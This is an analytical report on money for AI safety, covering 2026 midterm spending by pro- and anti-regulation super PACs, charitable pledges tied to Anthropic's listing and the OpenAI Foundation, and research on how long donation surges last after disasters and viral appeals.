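| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | At least $54M spent | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races not yet called |

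The figures for Public First and Leading the Future come from a post-election report, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They are hard to reconcile with other totals. Three weeks before the election, Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026) put spending by all AI safety groups and individual donors at $48 million, which is less than Public First later claimed on its own. Late spending could explain some of the gap, and Public First may also have counted public education or overheads.

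Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports an even larger total of over $180 million in donations to political groups from AI companies, executives and investors. The total includes donations from Anthropic, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation. It is also unclear whether all of Public First's money counts as AI safety funding, because Anthropic sells AI and critics accuse it of wanting regulation that would hold back its competitors. Anthropic says its concern about safety is genuine.

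### How the industry's donors withdrew

Leading the Future had announced $140 million in commitments. It reported no new donations between July and September, although it still had more than $20 million to spend. Brockman dropped plans for a second $25 million gift, and the investor Ron Conway said through a spokesman in October that he wouldn't give again.

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, argue that the incidents and the backlash against them made the super PAC's position untenable. This is plausible, but Brockman gave a more immediate reason in a message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, writing that the super PAC had become too much of a distraction for people at OpenAI. Many employees had been angry since the attack on Bores in June, before the incidents, so the events of the summer may have strengthened an existing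 internal revolt.

The attack on Bores had also brought new money to the other side. For some donors, their opponents' spending was a more direct motive than an alarming news story. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in effective altruism, told Curi that he started making political donations related to AI because of Leading the Future. He didn't want politicians to be afraid of discussing AI, as he thought many had been of discussing cryptocurrency in 2024.

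### What the election showed

Leading the Future won about 85% of its races in November, compared with 59% for Public First. But many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Less than a week before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future's biggest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future and a related super PAC spent $4.8 million on her, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

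The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of twelve competitive races, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). This widely quoted result is weak evidence about AI money, because Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent $166 million of the combined total, including $64 million against one Senate candidate in Ohio.

Public First and its allies had some successes. Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives, as did Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint of Montana, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that both were defeated. Gomez's defeat is more interesting because he was a sitting Democrat in a very good year for Democrats.

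Even so, nobody knows how many votes came from concern about AI risk. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger over data centres, which is not the same as fear of extinction. Voters were also unhappy about the cost of living and a war in Iran, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections (The Straits Times, *US midterms*).

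Election victories also don't guarantee votes in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, called for aggressive federal regulation of AI companies. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. However, Leading the Future has an easier task in Congress than Public First. A new law needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so a few well-placed allies may be enough to block or weaken one.

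### Does election money replace charitable giving?

Even if all of the $48 million that Curi reports would otherwise have gone to AI safety charities, the loss would have been minor for the field as a whole, equivalent to about 10% of its 2025 funding or less than 3% of what Manifund expects for 2026.

Large charitable grants continued. Kairos, which trains people for careers in AI safety, announced in September that it had raised $50 million, according to EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety*. In October Coefficient gave Epoch AI $22.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. Three payments of that size would total $68.2 million, so this is probably the first instalment of the three-year grant Coefficient had already announced.

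These grants show that election spending didn't stop foundations from giving, but foundations can't give to candidates anyway. Individual donors have to choose between candidates and charities. Campaign records don't show whether an Anthropic employee who gives $12,500 to candidates would otherwise have given it to a research charity, spent it or saved it. Finding out would require comparing the same people's charitable donations before and after they began giving to politicians.

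Eliosoff's account suggests that at least some of the money was new to the field, since he was reacting to a political threat. Anthropic's $40 million may also have been new, because it came from a company budget and served the company's own policy goals. But some advice encouraged donors to switch. *Open Thread 451* told readers that billionaires had already covered most of the obvious AI safety causes, and that candidates and partisan groups needed small donors more.

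Small campaign groups would suffer most if many people followed that advice, because they rely on the same kind of donor. Guardrails Alliance raised several hundred times as much as PauseAI had sought in its December appeal, so diverting 1% of Guardrails' income would have paid for the stipend programme several times over. The two groups may share few donors, but replacement could matter for small campaign groups even though its effect on the field's total funding is small.

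### What might last until 2028

Most election money is meant to be spent quickly. Public First's $15 million for Bores, more than SFF gave to AI safety in 2024, paid for a campaign that ended with the primary. Almost any political group's retained share would be close to zero if measured in 2027, which has no federal general election, so the fair comparison is with 2028.

Cryptocurrency offers a precedent for election money returning in a later cycle. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections and returned in 2026 with $166 million. Its donors had a continuing business interest in the outcome. Leading the Future's donors have one too, and the group says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign. Pro-safety donors mostly lack that business motive, although many of them expect AI to become more dangerous before the next election.

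They may also have much more to spend. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects share sales to make many AI employees rich, and worries that large sums of their money will go to the few established pro-safety organisations in Washington. He thinks this could provoke a backlash, and notes that heavy spending by industry has already made some candidates avoid the subject. He would prefer donors to fund a wider range of groups, including ones that appeal to different parts of each party.

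Some of what the money bought will outlast the campaign. Wiener and Rutinel will serve in the House until January 2029, and they know more about AI regulation than most of their colleagues. Public First and Guardrails Alliance now have staff, donor lists and some experience of what works.

Donor retention will also be easier to measure for campaigns than for charities. Federal records list everyone who gives a campaign more than $200, so in spring 2028 anyone will be able to check how many of the roughly 70 Anthropic employees who had given by March 2026 have given again.

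## Donations from wealth made at AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a share sale that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. About half of its employees have pledged shares through a scheme in which the company adds more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. These pledges and a fund that Anthropic set up are together worth around $250 billion at the listing price. That is about 70 times all the AI safety funding that Manifund has recorded since 2003. Very little of this money has reached a charity so far, and most of it may go to causes other than AI.

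KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders sold more than 23 million of their shares at $83 each. They received about $1.9 billion in cash. If they gave away 80% of it, charities would get roughly $1.5 billion, not much less than the $1.8 billion expected for all of AI safety in 2026. It isn't clear when the founders will start giving on this scale, or to whom.

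### How shares become grants

Employees of a private company can own valuable shares and still have little to give away, because the shares have no open market. Some companies let staff sell shares privately to investors. A number of Anthropic employees did this before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The political gifts employees made in early 2026 must have come from such sales or from their salaries and savings.

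A listing lets a company's shares trade publicly, but insiders usually can't sell theirs until a lock-up period ends. The lock-up is meant to stop them from flooding the market. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Most of them therefore can't move those shares into a donor-advised fund yet.

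After the lock-up, an employee will usually do better to give shares than to sell them and give the cash. Suppose the shares are worth $1 million, cost the employee almost nothing, and would incur 30% tax on the gain. Selling them first leaves $700,000 to give. If the employee puts the shares in a donor-advised fund, the charity that runs the fund can sell them tax-free and keep the whole $1 million.

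Anthropic then matches the donation, giving three shares for every one from longer-serving employees and one for every one from newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises an analysis by TechCrunch. A longer-serving employee's $1 million gift therefore becomes $4 million. An AI safety organisation receives none of this money until the employee recommends a grant to it, which could happen a week or 20 years later because the law sets no minimum payout for donor-advised funds.

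Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, considers this a scandal. In a debate with Alexander Berger, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he argued that wealth advisers are encouraging Anthropic's staff to take the tax benefit and leave the money invested in donor-advised funds. The firms that run these funds earn fees on whatever stays in them. Berger replied that the funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year on average, compared with about 5% for private foundations. But the average can be 20% even if most accounts pay out nothing, for example if one donor empties a $20 million account and four others each leave the same amount untouched.

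### Pledged, set aside and granted

In the table, Anthropic's pledges are valued at the listing price of $83 a share. The employee figure is the least certain because it relies on TechCrunch's estimate of how much employees have pledged.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Where the shares are now |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' 80% pledge | $112B | Mostly still the founders' own |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $71B | In an entity within the company |
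| Company match for employees | about $46B | Reserved by the company |
| Employees' own pledges | about $20B | Mostly under lock-up |
| Total | about $249B | |

These values change daily even when nobody makes or breaks a pledge. In July, *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa*, in Forbes' Croatian edition, put each founder's fortune at about $15.5 billion, which made the pledge worth $87 billion. By the listing, the pledge had gained another $25 billion. TechCrunch's total of up to $156 billion excludes the founders and uses a share price of about $95, reached after the listing.

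The amount of this wealth already in charitable accounts is unknown because the firms that run donor-advised funds don't publish figures for individual accounts. The lock-up suggests it is still small compared with the pledges. In October, the philanthropy adviser Ben Morton Wright told Spear's, in *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy*, that he was "not seeing hard evidence of billions being committed".

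Anthropic's own announced giving is smaller still, and none of it is clearly for AI existential risk. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and Anthropic separately gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. Groups that lobby for AI regulation therefore can't expect much from it. The fund could still pay for technical research, but in October Anthropic had not yet explained who would choose the recipients.

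Even money that a foundation reports as granted may not have reached a working charity. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, reported $126 million in grants for 2024. According to Observer, about $82 million of this went to a donor-advised fund whose filings don't show where the Huangs' money goes.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation already owns 26% of OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a pledge. The stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and about $220 billion by May 2026. The foundation has a short history as a grantmaker. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.5 million in the year before the restructuring, according to *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*.

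The foundation plans to give $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 0.5% of the value of its stake. By late September it had announced about four fifths of that sum and paid out about one fifth. It has also promised $25 billion over the long term, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

Only part of this is for AI safety. The field's expected total for 2026 includes an estimated $250 million from the foundation, but that covers its whole "AI resilience" programme, not just the safety of AI models. If half of the programme's money went to making AI models safe, the foundation would contribute $125 million to that work in 2026, much more than SFF but far less than Coefficient.

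The foundation is currently a public charity with no minimum payout, but Berger expects it to become a private foundation, which would normally have to pay out 5% a year, or $11 billion on a $220 billion stake. Reich pointed out that the foundation could meet its $1 billion promise for 2026 by putting the money in a donor-advised fund, though Berger doubted that it would try this.

### Longview and Macroscopic

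Two smaller grantmakers have grown quickly without waiting for a stock market listing. Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, directed over $60 million in 2025. A running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. That increase of $177 million is almost three times what it directed in all of 2025.

Macroscopic Ventures gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give $100 million in 2026. Some of its money may go to causes other than AI risk, since it also funds animal welfare and work on better public reasoning. Its future budgets may depend on how its investments in companies perform.

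If Longview reaches the $350 million estimated for 2026 and Macroscopic meets its target, their combined giving will have grown fivefold in a year, from $90 million to $450 million. Newly rich AI employees may account for some of the increase, but Anthropic's listing can't explain the growth in the first half of the year, when any donations from employees must have come from private share sales or money they already had.

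Pledges by company founders are rising even faster. Founders Pledge, a charity that asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their future wealth, told Forbes that its members pledged $1.2 billion in 2025 and more than $4 billion in the first half of 2026. Founders of AI companies made over a third of all its pledges by value. However, these pledges cover every cause, and most founders can't pay until they sell their companies or shares.

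### Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year

In September 2026, Berger told Smith that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. The figure is based on *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), an essay by the head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would have about $370 billion for charity and would spend 10% of it each year. Berger rounds the $370 billion up to $400 billion.

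The answer depends almost entirely on the value of two companies and the rate of spending:

| Charitable assets | 1.5% spent a year | 5% spent a year | 10% spent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400B | $6B | $20B | $40B |
| $200B | $3B | $10B | $20B |

The 1.5% column is based on Reich, who says that even the rich have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year in earlier periods of new wealth. His figures describe gifts from private fortunes, which the founders' shares still are, while Ransohoff's 10% applies to money already meant for charity, so the two rates aren't quite comparable. The Huangs' foundation, whose money is already in a charity, also reported grants of only about 1.4% of its assets in 2024, partly because Nvidia's share price had risen so fast. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that AI donors will behave much like earlier ones.

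There is also a good argument for a higher rate. Many AI employees think AI will transform the world within a decade, which gives them little reason to save for a foundation that will outlive them. Reich accepts that they would spend quickly if they acted on this belief.

Donations of $40 billion a year look unlikely in the next few years, because the OpenAI Foundation plans to give only $1 billion in 2026. Its stake makes up more than half of the assets in the forecast, and giving 10% of that stake each year would mean giving $22 billion. Unless the foundation expands its giving very quickly, Anthropic's founders and employees would have to give most of the $40 billion, or more than a fifth of the roughly $180 billion they hold in the forecast.

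Berger told Reich that both inputs are "highly uncertain" and that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single number suggests. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) also stresses that the forecast depends on both companies listing, and OpenAI was still preparing its listing in October. Coefficient would probably handle some of the new money, so Berger, its chief executive, has an interest in the forecast.

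Even a small share of the $40 billion would greatly increase funding for AI risk. The field received about $500 million in 2025, or 1.25% of that sum. If 5% went to AI safety, the field would get $2 billion a year, more than the total expected for 2026. But if donors spend only $6 billion a year, the same 5% would be $300 million, less than Coefficient alone committed in August 2026.

### Where AI employees give

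The best-documented appeal to AI company staff was for farm animal welfare. In August 2025 Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient's farm animal programme, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which is popular with AI researchers. Patel offered to match up to $250,000 in donations to FarmKind, a platform that raises money for charities opposing factory farming. Bollard was so worried that the appeal would fail embarrassingly that he privately asked existing donors to be ready to give if few others did.

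Listeners used up the match in less than two days. Bollard and Patel then looked for more donors to extend it, and the appeal raised nearly $2.5 million. Bollard estimates 80% to 90% of the donors had never supported the cause before, and says most worked at AI companies. A few months later, MIRI's fundraiser had a larger match and publicity from a bestselling book, but raised $1.8 million before matching.

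Patel made it easy to give. He told listeners that a dollar would keep ten hens out of cages, named one place to send it and set a target. People who worry about AI have rarely received such a simple request.

Donors linked to the AI industry gave about $40 million to farm animal causes in the first seven months of 2026, according to Bollard. This is more than SFF gave to AI safety in all of 2025. Fore (2026), in *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million*, credits the podcast with the whole sum, but some donors may never have heard the episode, since Bollard and Patel had also been holding dinners at AI companies to talk to staff about factory farming.

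The AI employees were responding to an appeal for animals, so none of this proves that they prefer animals to AI safety. They may give more to AI research. An adviser at JPMorgan told Forbes that his clients in the industry are also interested in AI safety, preventing pandemics and nuclear war, medical research and the effects of automation on jobs. TechCrunch's interviews with Anthropic staff suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to effective altruism.

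But effective altruists also disagree about which causes to fund. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have promised 10% of their income or wealth through Giving What We Can, which divides its work between global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity. Outside donors gave over $300 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in the two years before it became Coefficient, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of it went to global health. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expects other donors to give much more to global health later.

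### When the share price halves

The pledges will also be worth less if AI shares fall. By the time Anthropic listed, the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, and some investors feared a bubble.

Suppose three foundations each start with $100 million in one AI company's shares and promise $10 million a year in grants for ten years. Each pays the first $10 million and has $90 million left. The first then keeps all its remaining shares, the second sells half, and the third sells everything and holds cash. The share price then halves. The table ignores interest and fees.

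| | Keeps all shares | Sells half | Sells everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after the first year's grants | $90M | $90M | $90M |
| Left after the price halves | $45M | $67.5M | $90M |
| Budget for each of the next nine years | $5M | $7.5M | $10M |
| Budget if the price doubles instead | $20M | $15M | $10M |

The foundation that kept its shares must either halve its grants or keep paying $10 million a year and run out of money in the middle of the sixth year. The foundation that sold can keep every promise, as MIRI could after selling its MKR tokens in 2021, but it gains nothing if the share price doubles. A donor who thinks the company is undervalued may accept the risk of keeping the shares, but a research institute that has hired 20 people on a five-year promise of funding would presumably prefer the donor to sell.

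Getting grants from many AI donors would not protect the institute much if they all held the same company's shares. A fall in AI shares would hit the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's staff at the same time. It would also reduce the value of Anthropic's matching contributions, because the company has set aside a fixed number of shares, not a fixed sum. The collapse of FTX in 2022 exposed the same weakness.

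### Who pays the people who check AI companies?

Some organisations that receive this money will investigate the companies that made their donors rich. Stan writes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its funding will rise and fall with AI companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025 and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI in 2026.

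A serious accident would probably make AI shares fall, which could cut the budget for such investigations just when the public most needed them. Investigators may also feel pressure to avoid publishing findings that would hurt a donor's shares. If a donor held $1 billion in one company's shares and funded a group that tests the company's models, a published finding that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the donor $50 million, more than the whole Redwood grant. Even if the donor never complained, the group's managers could work out the size of the loss themselves.

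Redwood isn't a very good example yet. Coefficient's money still comes mainly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, and he and Tuna have no stake in OpenAI, the company under investigation. In late 2025 their Anthropic stake was small compared with the money in Good Ventures, although the stake must have grown since. If anything, an investor in Anthropic might benefit from a harsh report on OpenAI.

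Funders' ties to Anthropic will matter more if its staff become major funders themselves. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in the company, and its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Coefficient's co-founder Holden Karnofsky. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is an "Anthropic Foundation" and says it doesn't have the personal stakes that the companies have in their rivalry. He also argues that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. Governments have struggled to keep skilled staff at their own AI safety institutes, and few people want AI companies to regulate themselves.

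He is probably right that money from AI wealth is better than no money, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Donors can reduce it by selling their shares before they fund anyone who examines the company. They can also give multi-year grants with no conditions, so that an unwelcome report doesn't immediately threaten the next year's salaries. Neither step would stop donors from feeling loyal to former colleagues.

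Some groups, including FLI and Astralis, avoid conflicts of interest by refusing AI companies' money. This works as long as other donors can pay, but if every group did it, the field would depend even more on Coefficient. Government institutes have a safer source of income in taxes, though ministers who want AI companies to invest in their country can also have conflicts.

### Can organisations use the money well?

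Charities disagree about whether they could spend a windfall this large. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the nonprofit sector has the talent and speed to use it, and that tech donors are wrong to think otherwise. America's 1.8 million nonprofits already use about $600 billion in donations each year, so another $40 billion would add only 7%.

This argument holds for food banks and medical charities, but not for AI safety. An extra $2 billion a year would more than double the field's expected funding for 2026. It would pay for about 57 organisations with Redwood's level of funding, and there are far too few experienced people to run them. Too much money could raise salaries and keep weak projects going without producing much more research.

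Even charities with simple programmes need time to prepare before they expand. GiveDirectly sends cash to poor households, which need mobile phones to receive the payments. In 2026 it raised investment to build a supply chain for phones costing about $15 each. AI safety groups can't prepare in the same way, because they mainly need experienced researchers and managers.

The donors also need people to choose the grants. Reich says that wealthy people in Silicon Valley usually want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetime and avoid hiring a large staff, but can normally manage only two of the three. The Gates Foundation hoped to stay small and now has at least 1,000 employees, while Coefficient has about 180. The OpenAI Foundation seems to have had only about two people working on AI safety grants in August, although it might give $250 million to AI resilience in 2026.

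Reich proposes that new donors give through organisations such as Coefficient. They would not have to build their own foundations, but Coefficient, already the field's largest funder, would control even more of the field's money. Berger expects far less than half of the new donors' money to follow Coefficient's advice, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will make its own decisions.

Others are trying to create more places for the money to go. Founders Pledge has 16 researchers studying how charities could absorb ten times as much funding. Nick Fitz, an early Anthropic investor, and his business partner Griff Bohm want to set up an incubator that would teach people in their twenties to run well-funded nonprofits. An incubator can help with budgets and hiring, but it can't quickly teach the technical judgement needed to lead an alignment institute.

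Berger advises donors who already have cash to spend faster now, to fill urgent gaps and to build organisations that can use the later money. Those organisations risk hiring in anticipation of donations that arrive late or turn out to be small. Redwood's current two-year grant will end in 2028, about a year after most Anthropic employees can first sell their shares. If AI shares have crashed by then, or the employees have chosen other causes, Redwood will probably have to ask Coefficient for another grant.

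## How long donation surges last at other causes

Public interest in a serious problem often rises fast and then fades while the problem is still largely unsolved. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages. He was interested in political pressure rather than donations, but his account helps explain why money that follows the news so often disappears.

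At first only experts and interest groups are worried, although conditions may already be very bad. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can soon solve the problem. In the third stage they gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and require sacrifices, often because millions of people benefit from whatever causes the problem. Interest then declines as some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject out of fear, and others get bored. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it did before the cycle began.

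Downs thought that institutions created during the period of alarm almost always survive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's "War on Poverty". Another agency replaced it in 1975, but some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, still exist. Hogwood (1985) tested part of the theory and found that government organisational activity on an issue usually peaks when public concern does, or just after. The British government's AI institute fits this pattern, since it began in 2023, the year American concern about AI jumped.

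According to Downs, a problem is likely to go through the cycle if most people don't suffer from it directly, if its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and if it is no longer exciting. AI existential risk meets the first two conditions, but AI is still exciting. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has also barely changed since 2023, whereas the theory would predict a decline. New incidents may have kept the subject in the news, or people may be worried about their jobs, which is a more personal problem than most of Downs's examples.

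To measure how attention affects donations, researchers need to know what charities would have received without that attention. There have been too few AI episodes to estimate this. Natural disasters are more useful because they happen often and at unpredictable times.

### News coverage after the 2004 tsunami

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 left about 230,000 people dead or missing, and US charities raised about $1.6 billion for relief. In *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami*, Brown and Minty (2006) tracked daily online donations to eight relief charities for the following 100 days. They compared these with the time three evening news programmes spent on the tsunami and the number of words about it in the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Their model allowed for differences between charities, the passage of time, a tax deadline and the many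 days on which a charity received nothing.

An extra minute of television news raised a charity's donations that day by about 13% of its daily average, or roughly $9,600. A typical 700-word newspaper article raised them by about 18%.

News and donations might have risen together for some other reason, such as charities advertising more when the story was prominent. Brown and Minty therefore looked at days when news from the Iraq war displaced tsunami coverage on television. The war had no obvious direct effect on donations to these charities, none of which worked in Iraq. The estimated effect of a minute of news was almost unchanged, at 13% to 14%, which makes it more likely that the coverage itself caused the donations.

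Donations also declined over time, regardless of the amount of coverage. The model predicts the same fall between the first and tenth days as between the tenth and hundredth. From the ninth day to the tenth, the predicted fall is 13.5% of an average day's donations, so one more minute of news than the day before would roughly offset it.

The tax deadline had a much stronger effect. Congress let Americans deduct tsunami donations made up to 31 January 2005 from their 2004 taxes. On the last day, donations rose by about 220% of the daily average, the same effect as about 17 extra minutes of news coverage. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser had a similar rush on 31 December, when the tax year and a matching offer both ended.

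These are averages, and results varied widely between charities. More television coverage had no detectable effect on donations to two of the eight charities and slightly reduced donations to another, perhaps because its usual donors gave to a different charity instead. Brown and Minty requested data from about three dozen charities, and the eight that agreed may not be typical.

Donations also depend on the kind of news story. After a cyclone hit Myanmar in 2008, reports of events increased donations, while human-interest stories and stories about institutions had no clear effect, according to Brown and Wong's *Does the Type of News Coverage Influence Donations to Disaster Relief?* If this holds for AI, a report that AI agents have broken into a company should bring in more money than an interview about a book. But a cyclone report describes people who need food and shelter, and readers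 of the AI story may not see how a donation would help.

### Do appeals create new giving?

A surge in donations to one charity might reduce donations to other charities, or to the same charity later. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) studies both possibilities using data from British bank accounts set up for charitable giving. The data cover 4.5 million donations by about 107,000 people to more than 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In that period the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which represents 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals.

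The researchers compared donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with donations at other times, allowing for the season, holidays and long-term trends.

| Weeks after the appeal began | DEC and its members | All other charities |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 381% above normal | 10% above normal |
| 5–9 | 54% above normal | below normal |
| 10–14 | 12% above normal | close to normal |
| 15–19 | normal | normal |
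| Whole period | 71% above normal | no overall change |

If the first five weeks count as the peak, the aid charities' retained share was 0.14 in the next five weeks, 0.03 in the five after that and about zero from week 15. The size of the surge made no difference. The appeal for Haiti raised more than three times as much as the one for Syria, but giving had returned to the same level 20 weeks after each.

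The pattern in the United States seems similar. A philanthropy researcher wrote in Generocity (2021) that about half of disaster donations usually arrive within four to six weeks, and that donations slow to a trickle by the fifth or sixth month.

Donations to the DEC charities didn't fall below normal after the surge. Other charities received some donations earlier than usual but lost nothing overall, so total giving rose by almost 7% over the 20 weeks. But donations to health charities were about 5% below normal for the period. The people in the study were unusually generous, and just over half belonged to the top tenth of British donors.

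It is less clear why other charities gained at first. Scharf and colleagues argued in 2017 that a general reminder to give couldn't explain it, because only people who donated to disaster appeals gave more to other charities. But in a 2022 interview with the American Economic Association, *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question*, Sarah Smith favoured a version of that explanation, suggesting that people thinking about a disaster appeal also remember other causes. Either way, a charity that gains donations during someone else's appeal should not assume that the extra donations will continue.

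Tornadoes provide a separate test of whether new giving replaces old. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2020) uses US tax records to study giving after 327 deadly tornadoes between 2002 and 2017. It looks at people who lived in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, since people closer to it might have lost money or given help in kind. Each death increased these people's combined donations by about $2.2 million, though the margin of error runs from close to zero to above $4 million.

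Charities near the tornado received about $740,000 more per death, and charities near the donors lost nothing measurable. The records are annual, so they can't show how quickly the extra giving ended. The increase depended heavily on who the victims were. Deaths in other states had no clear effect on giving, even when those states were nearby. The first death also had a much larger effect than each additional one, so donors seem to respond more to whether a disaster happened than to its scale. This is discouraging for organisations whose main argument is that billions of lives are at stake.

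Some of the extra money may come from political donations. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found that gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. Studies that count only gifts to charities would miss that drop. The finding also makes it more plausible that some of the money AI safety supporters gave to candidates in 2026 would otherwise have gone to charities.

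### The Ice Bucket Challenge

In summer 2014 millions of people filmed themselves being drenched in ice water and challenged their friends to do the same or donate. The main beneficiary was the ALS Association, an American charity for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. It raised $115 million, according to its *New report shows significant increases in ALS research spending* (2019).

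The association had a $20 million operating budget before the challenge, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In a Second Go-Around, Response to Ice Bucket Challenge Is Muted*. The table uses that budget as the association's income before the challenge, and adds the $115 million to it to estimate the peak.

| Year ending in January | Gifts and grants received | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
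| 2014 | about $20M | earlier level |
| 2015 | about $135M | peak |
| 2019 | $29.4M | 0.08 |
| 2020 | $34.2M | 0.12 |
| 2023 | $48.6M | 0.25 |

The figures for 2019 and 2020 come from tax returns summarised in GrantWatch's *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Assn*. The 2023 figure, which includes bequests, comes from the ALS Association's *Financial Statement FY23* (2024). If income before the challenge was $25 million, the 2019 share would fall to 0.04. An income of $29.4 million doesn't prove that the challenge had a lasting effect, because a charity growing by 8% a year from $20 million would have reached the same income by then.

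The people who gave in 2014 are also unlikely to explain the rise after 2019, because donors drift away over time and their contribution should have shrunk. Later fundraising and bequests are more likely explanations, although the association may have used some of its windfall to pay for better fundraising. ProPublica's *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Assn* lists contributions of $65.8 million for the year to January 2025. By then the association had absorbed 17 of its local chapters, according to the BBB Wise Giving Alliance, so that figure is not comparable with those from earlier years.

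To bring people back, the ALS Association repeated the Ice Bucket Challenge in August 2015 and ran a campaign called #ChallengeALS to teach participants about the disease. It raised only $1 million that August, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *As Summer Heats Up, Enterprising Nonprofits Dream of Viral Ice Buckets*. That is less than 1% of what the original challenge raised.

Most of the new donors had little connection to the cause. The ALS Association's list of active donors grew from one million to four million, according to The NonProfit Times' *Refilling The Ice Bucket ALSA plans encore awash in donors and cash*. Before the Ice Bucket Challenge, the largest age group on the list was people aged 45 to 64, many of whom probably knew someone with the disease. Afterward it was people aged 18 to 34. Many of the new donors gave because a friend named them in a video, which gave them little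 reason to give again.

The money lasted much longer than the donors' support. The ALS Association increased its annual research funding by 187% and expanded its support for treatment centres. It later said that it was spending far more than it raised, as one would expect of a charity using up a windfall over several years. In January 2023 it still had a $40 million reserve. A charity can therefore do a lot with a surge even if its retained share is close to zero, as MIRI did with its cryptocurrency gifts.

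### The ACLU and a continuing opponent

The surge at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which defends individual rights mainly through lawsuits, lasted longer. Donations rose after Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2016. Over one weekend in January 2017, after he barred travellers from several mainly Muslim countries, the ACLU received about $24 million online, compared with around $4 million in a normal year. Its membership grew from roughly 400,000 before the election to more than 1.8 million about 15 months later.

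At the same point after a disaster appeal, donations to the DEC charities would have been back to normal for almost a year. The ACLU's membership count shows that its support was still far above its earlier level, but not what share of the surge in income it retained, because members pay very different amounts.

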